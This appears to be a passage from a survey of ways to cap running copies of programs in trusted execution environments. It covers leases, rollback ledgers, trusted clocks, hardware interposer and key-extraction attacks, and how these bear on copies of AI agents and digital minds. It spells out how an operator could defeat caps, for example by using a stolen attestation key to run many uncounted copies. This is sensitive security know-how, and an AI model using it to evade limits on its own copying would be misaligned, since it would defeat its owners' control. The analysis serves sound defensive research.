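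Chu and colleagues tested Rollbaccine on AMD SEV-SNP machines at Azure. PostgreSQL lost 15 percent of its throughput with Rollbaccine and 35 percent on Azure's own replicated disks, which do not protect against rollback. Overhead was at most 19 percent in most tests. The exception was a simulated mail server that forces data to disk every four operations, which lost 71 percent of its throughput and took 2.7 times as long per operation. A PIN service that saves every guess before answering would resemble the mail server more than the database.

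Recovery is slow. Checking a 600-gigabyte disk took about six and a half minutes, and replacing all of its contents would add another 32 minutes. If both machines are in one cloud, the provider can still destroy the data by stopping both, though it cannot make the application accept old data. Placing the backup with another provider prevents this, but messages between the two clouds in the test took 23 milliseconds instead of 0.3, and PostgreSQL ran slower than in any other Rollbaccine configuration.

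### Restoring old data on purpose

All these systems treat a return to old data as an attack or a fault to repair, even when the owner wants it. Rebound, the system in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, permits authorised restores by saving the old data as a new version. Suppose release 12 fails and the administrator wants release 9 back. Rebound creates release 13 with the contents of release 9, raises the counter from 12 to 13, and records where the contents came from. The old seal on release 9 remains invalid, so Rebound still rejects the original file if an attacker supplies it.

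The administrator also needs a trustworthy list of releases to choose from. If the list is in ordinary storage, an attacker can supply an old copy with a valid old seal and lead the administrator to choose a release with a known security hole. Rebound computes a single hash over the catalogue of versions, the list of named snapshots and the log of all changes, and seals it with the current counter value. An old list does not match this hash. To withdraw a release, the administrator adds an entry that bars it from future restores. Nobody can remove that entry, even if the release's files are gone.

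In tests with GitLab, a service for building and deploying software, restoring release 9 took about 20 seconds, of which Rebound accounted for less than one second. Building and deploying a large database program took 230 seconds with Rebound and 220 without it. Rebound needs up to a second for each item it updates, which is acceptable for software releases but too slow for individual payments. It also needs an outside counter.

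A dishonest administrator can still order a harmful restore, but Rebound prevents them from hiding it from an auditor. The paper leaves stronger safeguards, such as requiring approval from two of three people, to future work. An authorised restore passes all of Rebound's checks, so if the owner has a motive to break a limit, someone else must have the authority to approve restores.

If a PIN service restores a complete snapshot, it also rolls back the guess counts. Rebound can restore selected items, so the service could recover its damaged files without changing the counts.

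## Leases and provisioning services that cap running instances

ROTE, Nimble and similar systems keep a program to one history, but they do not limit how many instances of it run. A developer who wants at most ten instances, on any number of machines, needs a trusted party that admits each one and refuses the eleventh. ReplicaTEE, which Soriente and colleagues designed for cloud services that grow and shrink with demand, provides such a party. It controls admission by withholding a secret that the program needs, such as a server's private key.

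### Admission

In ReplicaTEE, a layer of management enclaves handles the instances, and a group of storage servers keeps the records. The servers run MinBFT, a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol. It needs only 2*f* + 1 servers to tolerate *f* compromised ones, because a small enclave on each server numbers that server's messages and never reuses a number.

The program's owner attests a management enclave and gives it the secret, the program's measurement and the maximum number of instances. The owner can then go offline.

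1. The cloud starts a new enclave from the program file and notifies the management enclave that is acting as master.
2. The master attests the new enclave and agrees on an encryption key with it. It stores a record of the instance with the status "attested". The instance's identifier includes a hash of the agreed key, which distinguishes it from other instances of the same code.
3. The master reads the program's records and counts the running instances. Nine is below the limit.
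4. The master sends the new instance the secret and the time at which its lease ends. A lease is permission to run for a limited time, and it lapses unless somebody renews it.
5. The master changes the instance's status to "running".

An eleventh instance would stay at "attested" and never receive the secret. If the master crashes between steps 4 and 5, another management enclave takes over and resends the secret to the same instance, which does no harm.

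In tests, ReplicaTEE took about 270 milliseconds to admit an instance, including 260 for attestation. With three storage servers, it could admit up to 85 instances a second.

The cap covers only programs that need a secret. Soriente and colleagues acknowledge that a cloud provider can start any number of enclaves that need none. The cap also works only if the program keeps the secret only in memory. If an admitted instance seals it to disk, a second instance on the same processor can unseal it without contacting ReplicaTEE.

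The published protocol also seems to leave a gap, because the management enclaves read and write a program's whole record at once and the storage offers only plain reads and writes. Suppose the operator pauses a master that has just read the record, and a second master takes over and admits another instance. If the first master then resumes and writes back its outdated copy, the new instance is erased from the record and another could be admitted in its place. Soriente and colleagues analyse two masters that handle the same request, but not this case. The erased instance's lease would not be renewed, so the excess should last no longer than one lease. A conditional write, like Nimble's append with an expected index, would prevent the outdated copy from being written.

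### Removal

When demand falls, the cloud asks the master to remove an instance. The master cannot confirm that the instance has stopped, because an operator who keeps it running can block its messages. ReplicaTEE therefore marks the instance "to be deleted" and keeps counting it until its lease ends. The program must halt then unless it has received a renewal. The service relies on the attested code and the instance's clock, so it does not need to trust the operator's claim that the instance has stopped.

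The published routine runs as the lease nears its end and immediately deletes the record, without allowing for differences between clocks. A new instance could therefore start slightly before the old one stops.

In *Seamless Provisioning and Decommissioning of Trusted Execution Environment-based Applications in the Cloud*, a shorter account of ReplicaTEE, Soriente, Karame and colleagues describe lease length as a trade-off between security and renewal overhead.

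Even under a cap, several instances can behave differently from one. If each instance of a PIN service keeps its own count and allows ten guesses, five permitted instances allow fifty. ReplicaTEE therefore lets instances share data through its storage servers. Soriente and colleagues tested this with DupLESS, a service that helps users derive encryption keys and has to limit their requests. One instance handled about 330 requests a second, and two handled about 600. They estimated that the storage could support roughly 30 instances.

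### Why a server cannot simply ask

Fernandez, Brito and colleagues (2023) present LLD, a system for programs that should have only one running instance, in *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality*. They first consider a simpler design in which every new instance contacts a server before doing anything else, and the server queries the existing instance to check whether it is still running.

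Suppose E is running, the operator starts a second instance, E′, and E does not reply when the server queries it. E may have crashed, or the operator may be holding back the messages. If the server admits E′, two instances may be running. If it waits for E to reply and E has crashed, the program never runs again.

A lease solves this by requiring E to halt unless it receives a renewal. So once enough time has passed without one, the server can admit E′, whether E crashed or the operator cut it off.

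### The lease record and the runtime check

In LLD, each program has a lease with its own ID. The lease service's record for it contains the ID of the instance that holds the lease and the time at which the lease expires. The holder can extend the lease. If another instance asks before the lease has expired, the service refuses and that instance terminates. After the lease has expired, a new instance can take it, and the old holder terminates at its next check. (The paper's one-line condition for a valid request reverses the comparison of times, but the surrounding description is clear.)

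The LLD runtime, a layer of code inside the same enclave as the program, checks the lease. It takes control every second and whenever the program makes a system call that could carry information out of the enclave. A system call is a request to the operating system, and an enclave's results can reach a client or a disk only through one. If the lease has expired, the runtime must renew it before the program can continue. The runtime extends SCONE, a framework for running existing programs in SGX, so developers do not have to change their programs.

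The lease service must also wait a little after the expiry time. Let *T* be the expiry time, ε the largest error of any clock in the system, and *P* the longest time between two checks. The service gives the lease to a new instance only when its own clock reads

*T + 2ε + P.*

The holder's clock may be slow by ε and the service's clock fast by ε, which accounts for 2ε. The holder may also check just before the lease expires and then run for up to *P* longer before checking again.

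### Guarding the lease service

An operator who can start a second copy of the lease service could have each copy admit an instance. LLD prevents this with a database called the LLD Store. The lease service caches the leases in memory for speed, but every change has to go through the store. The store accepts a change only if its own record still matches the value the lease service expects. If another copy of the service has already changed the record, the write fails and the copy that attempted it terminates.

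The operator could try to clone the store's own database servers too. Those servers run on a few fixed machines, each with a monotonic counter device that the enclave's configuration names. The counter's value includes the ID of the server instance that last raised it. A new server instance goes through these steps:

1. It reads the counter.
2. It tries to raise the counter by one and write its own ID. If the write fails, it terminates.
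3. It waits for *P* + 4ε before it starts work.

The existing instance reads the counter every *P* seconds and stops if it finds another ID. When an instance times a period, it can misread the start and the end by up to ε each, so its measurement can be off by 2ε. The old and new instances may err in opposite directions, so the new one adds 4ε to its wait. The wait fixes a weakness in the similar counter check in *Proof of Luck*, where an operator could start a new instance just after the old one had checked.

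The protection therefore depends on a list of specific counter devices, which someone trustworthy has to choose. Briongos and colleagues note that ROTE and Narrator need similar outside help at set-up.

In ReplicaTEE, owners build the management layer's public key into their programs, so the programs reject a second set of management enclaves with a different key. But the cloud provider sets up the storage servers, and the count of running instances is reliable only if an attacker controls at most *f* of them. This setup suits a provider worried about intruders. If the provider itself might want extra copies, the owner needs someone else to run the storage servers.

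### What Fernandez and colleagues tested

Fernandez and colleagues used SPIN, a program that works through every possible sequence of events in a model, to check that the counter protocol never lets two instances both act as leader on one machine. SPIN covered about 450 million states in 53 minutes, using a clock error of one time unit and a check period of five. The result supports the protocol that guards the store, but not the lease protocol built on top of it, for which they give only a prose argument.

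LLD added less than 12 percent overhead to the MariaDB database in a standard test of business transactions. The store's own database, run as an application with full protection, lost 43 to 49 percent of its performance, mostly because each write has to update a counter, which takes the device about 40 milliseconds.

### The arithmetic of a cap of N

LLD allows one instance per lease, so capping a program at *N* instances requires *N* leases, or slots. A new instance takes any free slot. The store has to assign the slot with a conditional write, or two new instances could take the same one.

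Let *L* be the length of a lease. If an instance crashes just after a renewal, nobody can use its slot for

*L + 2ε + P.*

With a lease of 60 seconds, a clock error of 0.05 seconds and a check every second, the service waits 60 + (2 × 0.05) + 1 = 61.1 seconds before freeing the slot. In a planned shutdown, the enclave could send an authenticated message as its last act. The operator cannot forge this message, so the service could free the slot at once.

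Instances should renew well before their leases expire. The table's figures are for instances that each renew after a third of their lease, with the same clock error and check period. The last column is for a cap of 1,000 instances.

| Lease | Longest outage that stops no instance | Longest wait for a crashed instance's slot | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 600 |
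| 60 seconds | 40 seconds | 61.1 seconds | 50 |
| 1 hour | 40 minutes | 1 hour and 1.1 seconds | 0.8 |

Renewal traffic is a minor obstacle. ReplicaTEE's storage handled up to 9,800 such updates a second with three servers and 4,700 with five. Choosing the lease length is harder, because a longer lease lets instances keep running through longer outages of the service but delays the replacement of crashed ones. With a one-hour lease, the service can be down for 40 minutes without stopping any instance, but a crashed instance can leave its slot empty for an hour.

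The cap limits how many instances run at once, but an attacker can still run many one after another. Suppose a PIN service has a cap of one instance and keeps its guess count only in memory. An attacker makes ten guesses, crashes the instance, waits 61.1 seconds for the slot to free up and starts again. A thousand rounds cover every four-digit PIN and take about 17 hours. A lease therefore has to be combined with protection against rollback or lost state, and LLD provides both.

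### If the lease service is unreachable

If the provisioning service becomes unreachable under a strict cap, each instance stops when its lease runs out, and no new one can start until the service returns. An operator can cause this by cutting the network, but cannot run extra copies by doing so.

Letting instances run past the end of their leases, in case the service is only briefly down, breaks the cap unless the service also counts the extra time. Suppose the cap is ten, the lease is 60 seconds, and each instance may run for another hour if it cannot reach the service. The operator starts ten instances and cuts them off from the service. After 61.1 seconds the service frees their slots, and the operator does the same with ten more, and so on. By the time the first batch stops, 60 batches are running, or 600 instances. If the service counts the hour as part of the lease, the cap holds,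 but a crashed instance then blocks its slot for more than an hour.

Several servers can share the lease records, as in both systems, so that one failure does not stop the service. The owner could also divide the slots between two independent services. If each controls five, the total cannot exceed ten, and if one fails, the other's five instances keep running. But neither service can use the other's free slots.

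### Where the time comes from

These calculations all depend on an instance's clock. ReplicaTEE used Intel's trusted time function, which Intel has since removed from Linux and never offered on servers. Fernandez and colleagues assume a trusted clock with a known maximum error and leave its design to future work. They suggest that, in the worst case, an instance could query an outside time server every time it reads the clock.

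*T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) shows how to measure a lease with an ordinary processor clock that the operator can tamper with. One use it names is limiting the number of running enclaves, for software licences or to slow password guessing. The basic rule is that the service's version of the lease must always cover the holder's. The holder starts its timer when it sends the request, and the service starts its own when it processes the request, so a delayed message can only shorten the holder's lease.

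The operator can change the clock's value or speed only while the enclave is interrupted, so T-Lease detects interruptions. When the processor interrupts an enclave, it saves the enclave's registers in a fixed area of memory. The T-Lease library writes a zero there, and a different value later means the enclave has been interrupted. The holder then has to renew its lease before doing anything else.

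The library detects changes in the clock's speed by timing the processor's random number generator, whose speed the operator cannot control. The measurement is imprecise, so an attacker could slow the clock by about 40 percent or speed it up by about 45 percent with a good chance of going undetected. Trach and colleagues calculate that the service's lease should be 1.45 / 0.55, or about 2.64, times as long as the holder's. An instance with a 60-second lease would then occupy its slot for 158 seconds. Their experiments used a factor of only two, which accepts some risk of an undetected attack. The guarantee held with a factor of three when they checked a model of the protocol in which clock speeds varied by up to 50 percent.

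Frequent interruptions also mean that T-Lease needs many renewals at a large scale. A normal-priority enclave thread ran for 15 milliseconds on average before an interruption. A thousand instances interrupted at that rate would need about 67,000 renewals a second, far more than ReplicaTEE's storage could handle. Giving the threads the highest priority raised the average to 650 milliseconds.

Enclaves on several machines can also keep time together. Triad, one such protocol, combines readings from other enclaves and a remote time server. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, found that an operator could make an enclave's clock run fast or slow by delaying selected messages from the time server. A slow clock would let an instance keep its lease too long. Triad's enclaves also adopt the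 latest time that any of them reports, so one fast clock can set the clocks on honest machines far ahead. If the lease service used a clock that was ahead, it would free slots while their holders were still running.

*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, also called TriHaRd, which uses other enclaves' clocks only to check for disagreement. An enclave serves the time only if its clock agrees with enough of the others and with the time server. The permitted drift is 15 microseconds per second, or about one millisecond between checks 64 seconds apart, which hardly affects the wait for a slot. But TriHaRd needs an honest operating system on more than half of the machines, so a licensee or cloud provider who controls all of them could defeat it.

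Confidential virtual machines have better clocks. According to Bettinger and colleagues, Intel TDX detects when a host tries to shift the guest's clock, and AMD SEV-SNP gives the guest a clock that the host cannot alter. A lease on one of these machines would need neither T-Lease's frequent renewals nor a group of time-keeping enclaves, but the machine's trusted computing base would include a whole operating system.

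### A pause just after the check

Even if an instance has a perfect clock, the operator can pause it after it checks its lease and before it acts. Suppose E's lease expires at 60 seconds. At 59.9 seconds E checks its lease, finds it valid and prepares to send a result, and the operator pauses it. At 61.1 seconds the lease service gives the slot to E′. The operator resumes E at 70 seconds, and E sends its result without another check. LLD's formula allows for a delay of *P* between checks, but a hostile operating system can pause an enclave for much longer.

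T-Lease closes this gap with Intel's Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX), a processor feature that groups memory operations so that either all take effect or none do. The library checks the lease and hands over the result inside one such group. If an interruption occurs between the two steps, the processor undoes the whole group, and the enclave must renew its lease and try again. The operator can still delay the message after the enclave hands it over, as any network might.

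Bettinger and colleagues list TSX among the features that Intel has since deprecated. A possible replacement is AEX-Notify, which TriHaRd uses to run its own code whenever an enclave resumes after an interruption. A lease check at that point should detect the pause. Also, if each result carried the number of the lease under which an enclave produced it, a recipient who had already heard from E′ could reject E's late message.

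### Computation that releases nothing

Checking for a lease before every output stops an instance without one from affecting anybody else, but not from computing. An operator might let it run unseen for a week and then obtain a lease just before it delivers the result. This hardly matters for a payment service, because the payment happens only when the result comes out, but with a licence that covers running time, the owner wants to limit the computation itself.

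LLD's check every second therefore matters even when a program sends nothing. If another instance has taken the lease, the check terminates the enclave, and the unfinished work in the enclave's memory is lost. The runtime relies on enclaves returning control to it at least once a second, so a program that computes for long stretches needs a timer or a check inside its main loop.

Neither type of check applies before admission, so an operator can run any part of the program that works without the secret, as often as the hardware allows. Developers who want to limit that computation have to encrypt whatever it depends on, such as the main code or data, and release the key only with a lease.

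### Identifying instances in newer systems

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 identify attested programs, but most do not cap the number running. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) describes a storage system that comes fairly close to a cap. Each confidential virtual machine generates a new key pair when it boots, and the private key never leaves its memory. A restarted machine counts as a new one, so its user has to attest it and supply the storage keys again. To move the work to another machine, a trusted party first removes the old instance from the service that tracks the latest version of the data, then adds the new one.

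This stops two instances from updating the same data, but the paper describes no lease. If the host fakes a machine's crash, the old instance could presumably continue computing from memory after its replacement has started.

TALOS, the migration system in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management*, keeps a registry of enclaves. When an enclave moves, the registry marks the old instance as finished and the new one as active. An enclave cannot restart without a migration token and a free place in the registry. Because the registry links each measurement to one active instance, it suits a cap of one better than a higher cap.

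Cloud providers can make instances harder to tell apart. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that several confidential virtual machines on one host may share a single attestation key supplied by a software TPM. The paper proposes a public registry of these keys so that verifiers can look for duplicates. To count running machines, the registry would also need a way to remove those that had stopped, such as a lease that expires unless renewed.

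Work on AI agents, programs that use AI models to carry out tasks, has mostly dealt with which agent is making a request and whether anyone has tampered with it, rather than how many copies are running. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), an agent's identifier is a hash of its public key, so two copies that hold the same key have the same identifier. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) calls for an attested identity that covers an agent's code, model and dependencies. That identity would expose a substituted model but would not distinguish exact copies.

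*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a scheme in which copies of an agent that share a secret key also have the same public key, so anyone can link them even though their histories differ. The scheme does not prevent such copies, and the paper leaves open whether designers should forbid them or accept them as a form of reproduction. The paper suggests keeping the key inside a TEE, which would make it harder to take to another machine, but does not implement this.

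Owners who care about total computation can limit that instead of counting instances. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock an AI chip for a set number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new licence. If a licence covers 100 hours of work by one copy of a program, ten copies use it up in ten hours. The chip also meters hidden computation, and it need not contact a server while it runs.

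Such a licence allows any number of copies to run for a short time, so it does not replace a cap where simultaneous copies are the danger. It also has to name a particular chip, or the operator could use it on several. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes similar licences with a budget and an expiry date for AI agents, notes that whoever holds the key that signs the licences has the real authority. It suggests splitting the key among several parties or giving it to a regulator or an escrow agent.

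## Physical attacks that create uncounted copies

Leases, ledgers and counters limit copies only if the processor protects the enclave's memory and the keys used for attestation. Someone who can reach the machine's memory modules can break this protection with equipment that costs less than $1,000. Few people have that access in a cloud company's guarded data centre. But the party a cap on copies is meant to restrain, such as a software licensee, may own the building and have years to work undisturbed.

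Many blockchain networks that use enclaves have the same problem. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail* that these networks admit any machine that passes attestation, wherever it is, even though hardware makers do not promise full protection against physical access.

### Old contents in a running machine

An enclave normally checks its counter when it restarts. An attacker who can make a running machine read old memory contents avoids this check because the enclave doesn't restart.

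Suppose the payment enclave has a balance of 300 in memory and pays it all out. The processor sends the new balance of zero to memory, but the attacker's hardware blocks the write. When the processor next fetches the balance from memory, it gets 300, and the enclave pays again.

Nimble could stop this second payment, because its endorsers would already be at the next index. But the endorsers, like ROTE's helpers, keep this state only in memory, so an operator who owns their machines could attack them in the same way. SVR3's larger quorums guard against this only if the attacker can reach few of the servers.

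Early versions of SGX defended against memory replay. The processor kept a counter for each piece of protected memory and changed it at every write, so old contents no longer matched. A tree of more counters and hashes protected these counters, and its top level stayed inside the processor.

The tree took up memory and slowed programs down, because the processor had to fetch several levels of it to check one piece of data. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that each extra level multiplies the memory the tree can protect by eight. According to *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), the early version protected at most 128 megabytes and the server version protects up to 512 gigabytes. That is 4,096 times as much, or 8⁴, so the old design would have needed four more levels to protect that much.

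Intel left the tree out of the server version. Johnson and colleagues at Intel state that this version still prevents software, but not hardware, from altering or replaying enclave memory. It keeps data secret from a hardware attacker only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once, not repeatedly as it changes. Intel first published this paper in 2021, years before researchers exploited these limits. TDX and SEV-SNP have no protection against hardware replay either.

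The 2024 BadRAM attack used a memory module that reported twice its real size. Two addresses then led to the same location, so an attacker could use one to change or replay data that a protected program had stored at the other. The attack mainly affected AMD's EPYC server processors, according to Heise's *BadRAM*. *Rogue Memory* notes that Intel's server SGX and TDX already checked for duplicate addresses at startup. AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory configuration.

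Battering RAM (2025) got around the startup checks with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the rest of the machine. The board behaves normally at startup and creates duplicate addresses later. The attack broke both server SGX and SEV-SNP, but only with DDR4 memory. The design of the newer DDR5 memory makes the attack impractical.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) attacked DDR5 in another way, using an interposer that makes the memory module discard selected writes without the processor noticing. The old data remains and still decrypts correctly. They used this to read a protected virtual machine's memory with TDX in its default mode, then restored the original data so that the victim showed no sign of the attack. TDX's stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, blocks tampering with other customers' virtual machines.

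Neither mode stops an attacker from changing the recorded measurement of their own virtual machine. The virtual machine can then run any code and still pass remote attestation as a trusted program. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

Physical attacks can also target the counters. Some Intel and AMD machines keep replay-protected counters in a flash chip on the main circuit board. *Hello Again* (2026) reports weaknesses in how both companies use these chips, and shows how an attacker could exploit those weaknesses to make unlimited PIN guesses for Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system. The Intel attack depends partly on a flaw in one manufacturer's flash chips, but the AMD attack works even if the chip has no flaw.

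### Ordinary software with a genuine key

A stolen attestation key undermines a cap on copies more than replayed memory does, because the thief can sign a statement that a particular enclave is running when no enclave exists. WireTap, a 2025 attack, extracted such a key from an SGX server. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the attack lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

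WireTap and TEE.fail use interposers that only observe memory traffic. Server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values and, with enough of them, work out a secret key. The early version of SGX resisted this because its encryption changed with every write.

Chuang and colleagues took a key from an Intel machine that the attestation system rated as fully trusted and up to date. SGX and TDX both rely on this key, so they could sign false statements for either one, on any computer. The consequences for a provisioning service like ReplicaTEE are easy to work out:

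1. An ordinary program contacts the service with a forged statement that it is an enclave running the right code.
2. The service checks the signature, counts one new instance and sends the secret.
3. The operator copies the program and the secret to a hundred machines.
4. A real enclave would halt when its lease ended, but the operator has removed that check from the copies. One of them keeps renewing the lease, so the service continues to count one instance.

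Chuang and colleagues also passed attestation for Nvidia's AI chips by presenting a statement from a chip in a different computer. The number of attested chips may therefore differ from the number of machines presented as having one.

An attacker may not need the attestation key if the program's own secrets are in memory. The blockchain platform Secret Network gives all its validating machines the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained this key by attacking the enclave on a single machine, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. They also extracted a program's signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors.

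### Keys stolen by software alone

AMD signs attestation reports in a separate secure processor, so watching main memory does not directly reveal the attestation key. But Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the secret from which AMD derives this key. They did this on Milan, the first generation of EPYC processors with SEV-SNP.

AMD had designed the key to change with each security update. The processor starts from a root seed, a secret fixed in the chip, and hashes it repeatedly. Version numbers run from 0 to 255, and newer versions use fewer hashes. Leaving out later steps, the seed for version *v* is

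*seed(v) = Hash applied (255 − v) times to the root seed.*

The seed for firmware version 10 is made by hashing a root seed 245 times, and the seed for version 11 by hashing it 244 times. Anyone who has the version 11 seed can hash it once to get the version 10 seed, but nobody can reverse the hash. An attacker who breaks old firmware should therefore not be able to impersonate a patched machine. Shen and Qin obtained the root seed, which let them calculate the key for every version, including future ones.

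AMD said it saw no need for action because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that firmware has blocked the attack's first step since 2021. This block is not enough to enforce a cap on copies, because the operator controls the firmware and can install an old version, extract the seed, and then forge reports from a fully updated machine.

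*Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on SEV-SNP that can forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* presents one that leaks data from confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. An operator of an affected machine could use such attacks even if someone else controls physical access to it.

### Equipment and makers' responses

The costs below for BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap come from SecurityWeek (for WireTap, from *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*), and those for TEE.fail and DDRop come from the researchers themselves.

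| Attack | Equipment | Main systems affected |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | $10 | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM (2025) | $50 | SGX on third-generation Xeon Scalable, and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX on third-generation Xeon Scalable, with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6, and SEV-SNP on Zen 5, with DDR5 |
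| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |

The DDRop figure is the cost of parts per device in a batch of ten, and excludes labour and research. Even so, these sums are far below the $170,000 that earlier work cited for watching a server's memory traffic.

Intel and AMD both treat interposers as outside what their products are meant to resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says TEE.fail does not change the company's earlier position on WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to the KU Leuven researchers who developed Battering RAM.

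This position is reasonable for a cloud customer whose provider guards its data centres, but neither company promises the protection needed to enforce a cap against a machine's owner. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors, so a real fix requires new chips. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel also plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX after its Diamond Rapids server processors. Switching to TDX will not by itself restore the lost protection, because DDRop works on TDX too.

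### Known machines in guarded buildings

Ordinary attestation identifies the code but not the building that houses the machine. To add this information, *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organisation that guards its machines sign a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. Before releasing a secret, a verifier carries out normal attestation and then checks that the processor's identifier matches one of these certificates. This adds about five milliseconds on Intel machines.

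The check works even against some stolen keys. The maker's certificate ties each attestation key to one processor, so a key taken from a machine in the attacker's possession identifies that machine, which is not on the list. But a key stolen from a listed machine would still pass. Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines.

Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for SGX and TDX. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. AMD lets cloud providers use attestation keys that identify the provider. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of processors and their locations, and its members must approve additions by majority vote.

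A cap on copies depends more on who guards the machines than on which scheme is used. If the licensee is the suspect, its certificate for its own machines is worthless. The program's owner would have to require machines that the licensee has never handled, in a building that someone else controls. Even there, De Meulemeester and colleagues warn of rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and governments that compel access. Their interposer takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack needs only software.

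Revoking a key or certificate stops a compromised machine from receiving new secrets. Under Sakurai's scheme, the organisation can do this itself, without waiting for the processor's maker. But the organisation first has to learn of the theft, and revocation does not remove secrets the thief already has.

Another safeguard is to split a secret across different makers' TEEs, as SVR3 does. This is weaker if all the machines are in one building, because TEE.fail and DDRop each work against both Intel and AMD. Splitting also suits a PIN service better than a program that has to run as a whole on one machine, where an attacker can find its complete state.

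### Why a patch cannot recall a copy

After a leak, the owner of a PIN service can replace its keys, and a bank can close an exposed account. The old secrets are then useless for anything that happens later. Neither remedy works for a program whose value lies in its own code and state. If an attacker has copied both in readable form, the copy will run on ordinary computers, with no attestation, lease or counter.

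A later patch may protect the next version of the program, and a new processor may resist the original attack, but neither affects a copy outside the enclave. The attacker can freely duplicate that copy and save and restore the state of each duplicate. The program's owner can deny these copies updates or access to online services, which may make them less useful over time, but cannot count them or shut them down.

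## What a count of enclaves says about copies of a program or a mind

A rule that allows one copy of a program could limit how many instances run at once, how many times the program starts, how many different histories it has, or how long it runs in total. People who want to limit the copying of digital minds need different limits depending on the harm they worry about. The number of copies that can vote on polling day matters to someone worried about a rigged election. If the worry is that somebody will question the same mind repeatedly from one saved state, the number of histories matters, even if only one copy ever runs at a time.

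### Four limits and the mechanisms for them

A lease limits how many instances run at once. A count-limited key, like those Sarmenta and colleagues designed, limits how many times a program starts, as long as nothing else can open its saved state. An append-only ledger such as Nimble limits the program to one recorded history. None of the three limits total running time, and the closest mechanism to that is a licence that unlocks a chip for a set number of operations.

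Each mechanism leaves the other quantities open:

- With a lease for one instance, an operator can run a program a thousand times in a row, each time from the same saved state.
- With a key that allows ten starts, all ten instances can run together for years. An honest machine that crashes ten times uses up the allowance.
- With a ledger, an operator can restart the program from its latest entry as often as they like, and an instance that records nothing leaves no trace.
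- With a licence for 100 hours of computation, an operator can run 100 instances for an hour each and give every one a different history.

A limit on starts also limits two of the other quantities, the number of running instances and the number of histories. Each execution follows one path, so a program that can start only ten times has at most ten running instances and ten histories. A limit of one would guarantee a single instance and a single history, but the program could not restart after a power cut.

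A limit on simultaneous instances also limits running time, because ten instances cannot run for more than ten instance-days in a day. This limit is loose for a mind, which may run faster than a human brain. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) measures the duration of an experience as clock time multiplied by the speed of computation. At a thousand times human speed, a single instance would experience about 2.7 years in a day. A limit on a mind's running time therefore has to be measured in computation rather than hours.

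An owner who cares about all four quantities has to combine mechanisms, and each mechanism adds another party to trust and another way for an honest instance to stop.

### A mind restarted from day 10

Suppose an operator starts a mind on day 0, saves its state on day 10, and stops it on day 20. The operator then loads the state from day 10 and runs it for another ten days.

Only one instance runs at a time, but the mind now has two histories. They share their first ten days and then separate, and the restarted mind remembers nothing of days 10 to 20.

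| Limit | Mechanism | Count in this case | Broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance at a time | Lease | 1 | No |
| One start | Count-limited key | 2 | Yes |
| One history | Ledger | 2 | Yes |
| 30 days of running at a fixed speed | Metered chip licence | 30 days | No |

If the operator had restarted the mind from its day-20 state instead, the lease, the key and the licence would all show the same figures. Only the ledger distinguishes the two cases, because a mind restarted from its day-10 state requests the latest entry, finds one from after day 10 and refuses to continue. But if the mind adds an entry only once a day, the operator can still rewind it by almost a day.

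The operator could also give the restarted mind exactly the same inputs and random numbers as before. Days 10 to 20 would happen again in every detail, so the mind would have run for 30 days but have only one distinct history. Memoir and the ledger design of Kaptchuk and colleagues both permit this repetition because the operator learns nothing new from it. That makes it harmless for a PIN service, but whether it is harmless for a mind depends on whether a second, identical run adds any experience.

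### Whether exact duplicates count separately

Bostrom (2006) asks in *Quantity of experience* whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He argues that there are two, a view called Duplication. The opposing view, Unification, holds that there is one experience with two physical bases.

The simplest argument against Unification involves copying a brain that is in severe pain. Under Unification, the copy would add no pain, so pain would be no reason against making it. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else.

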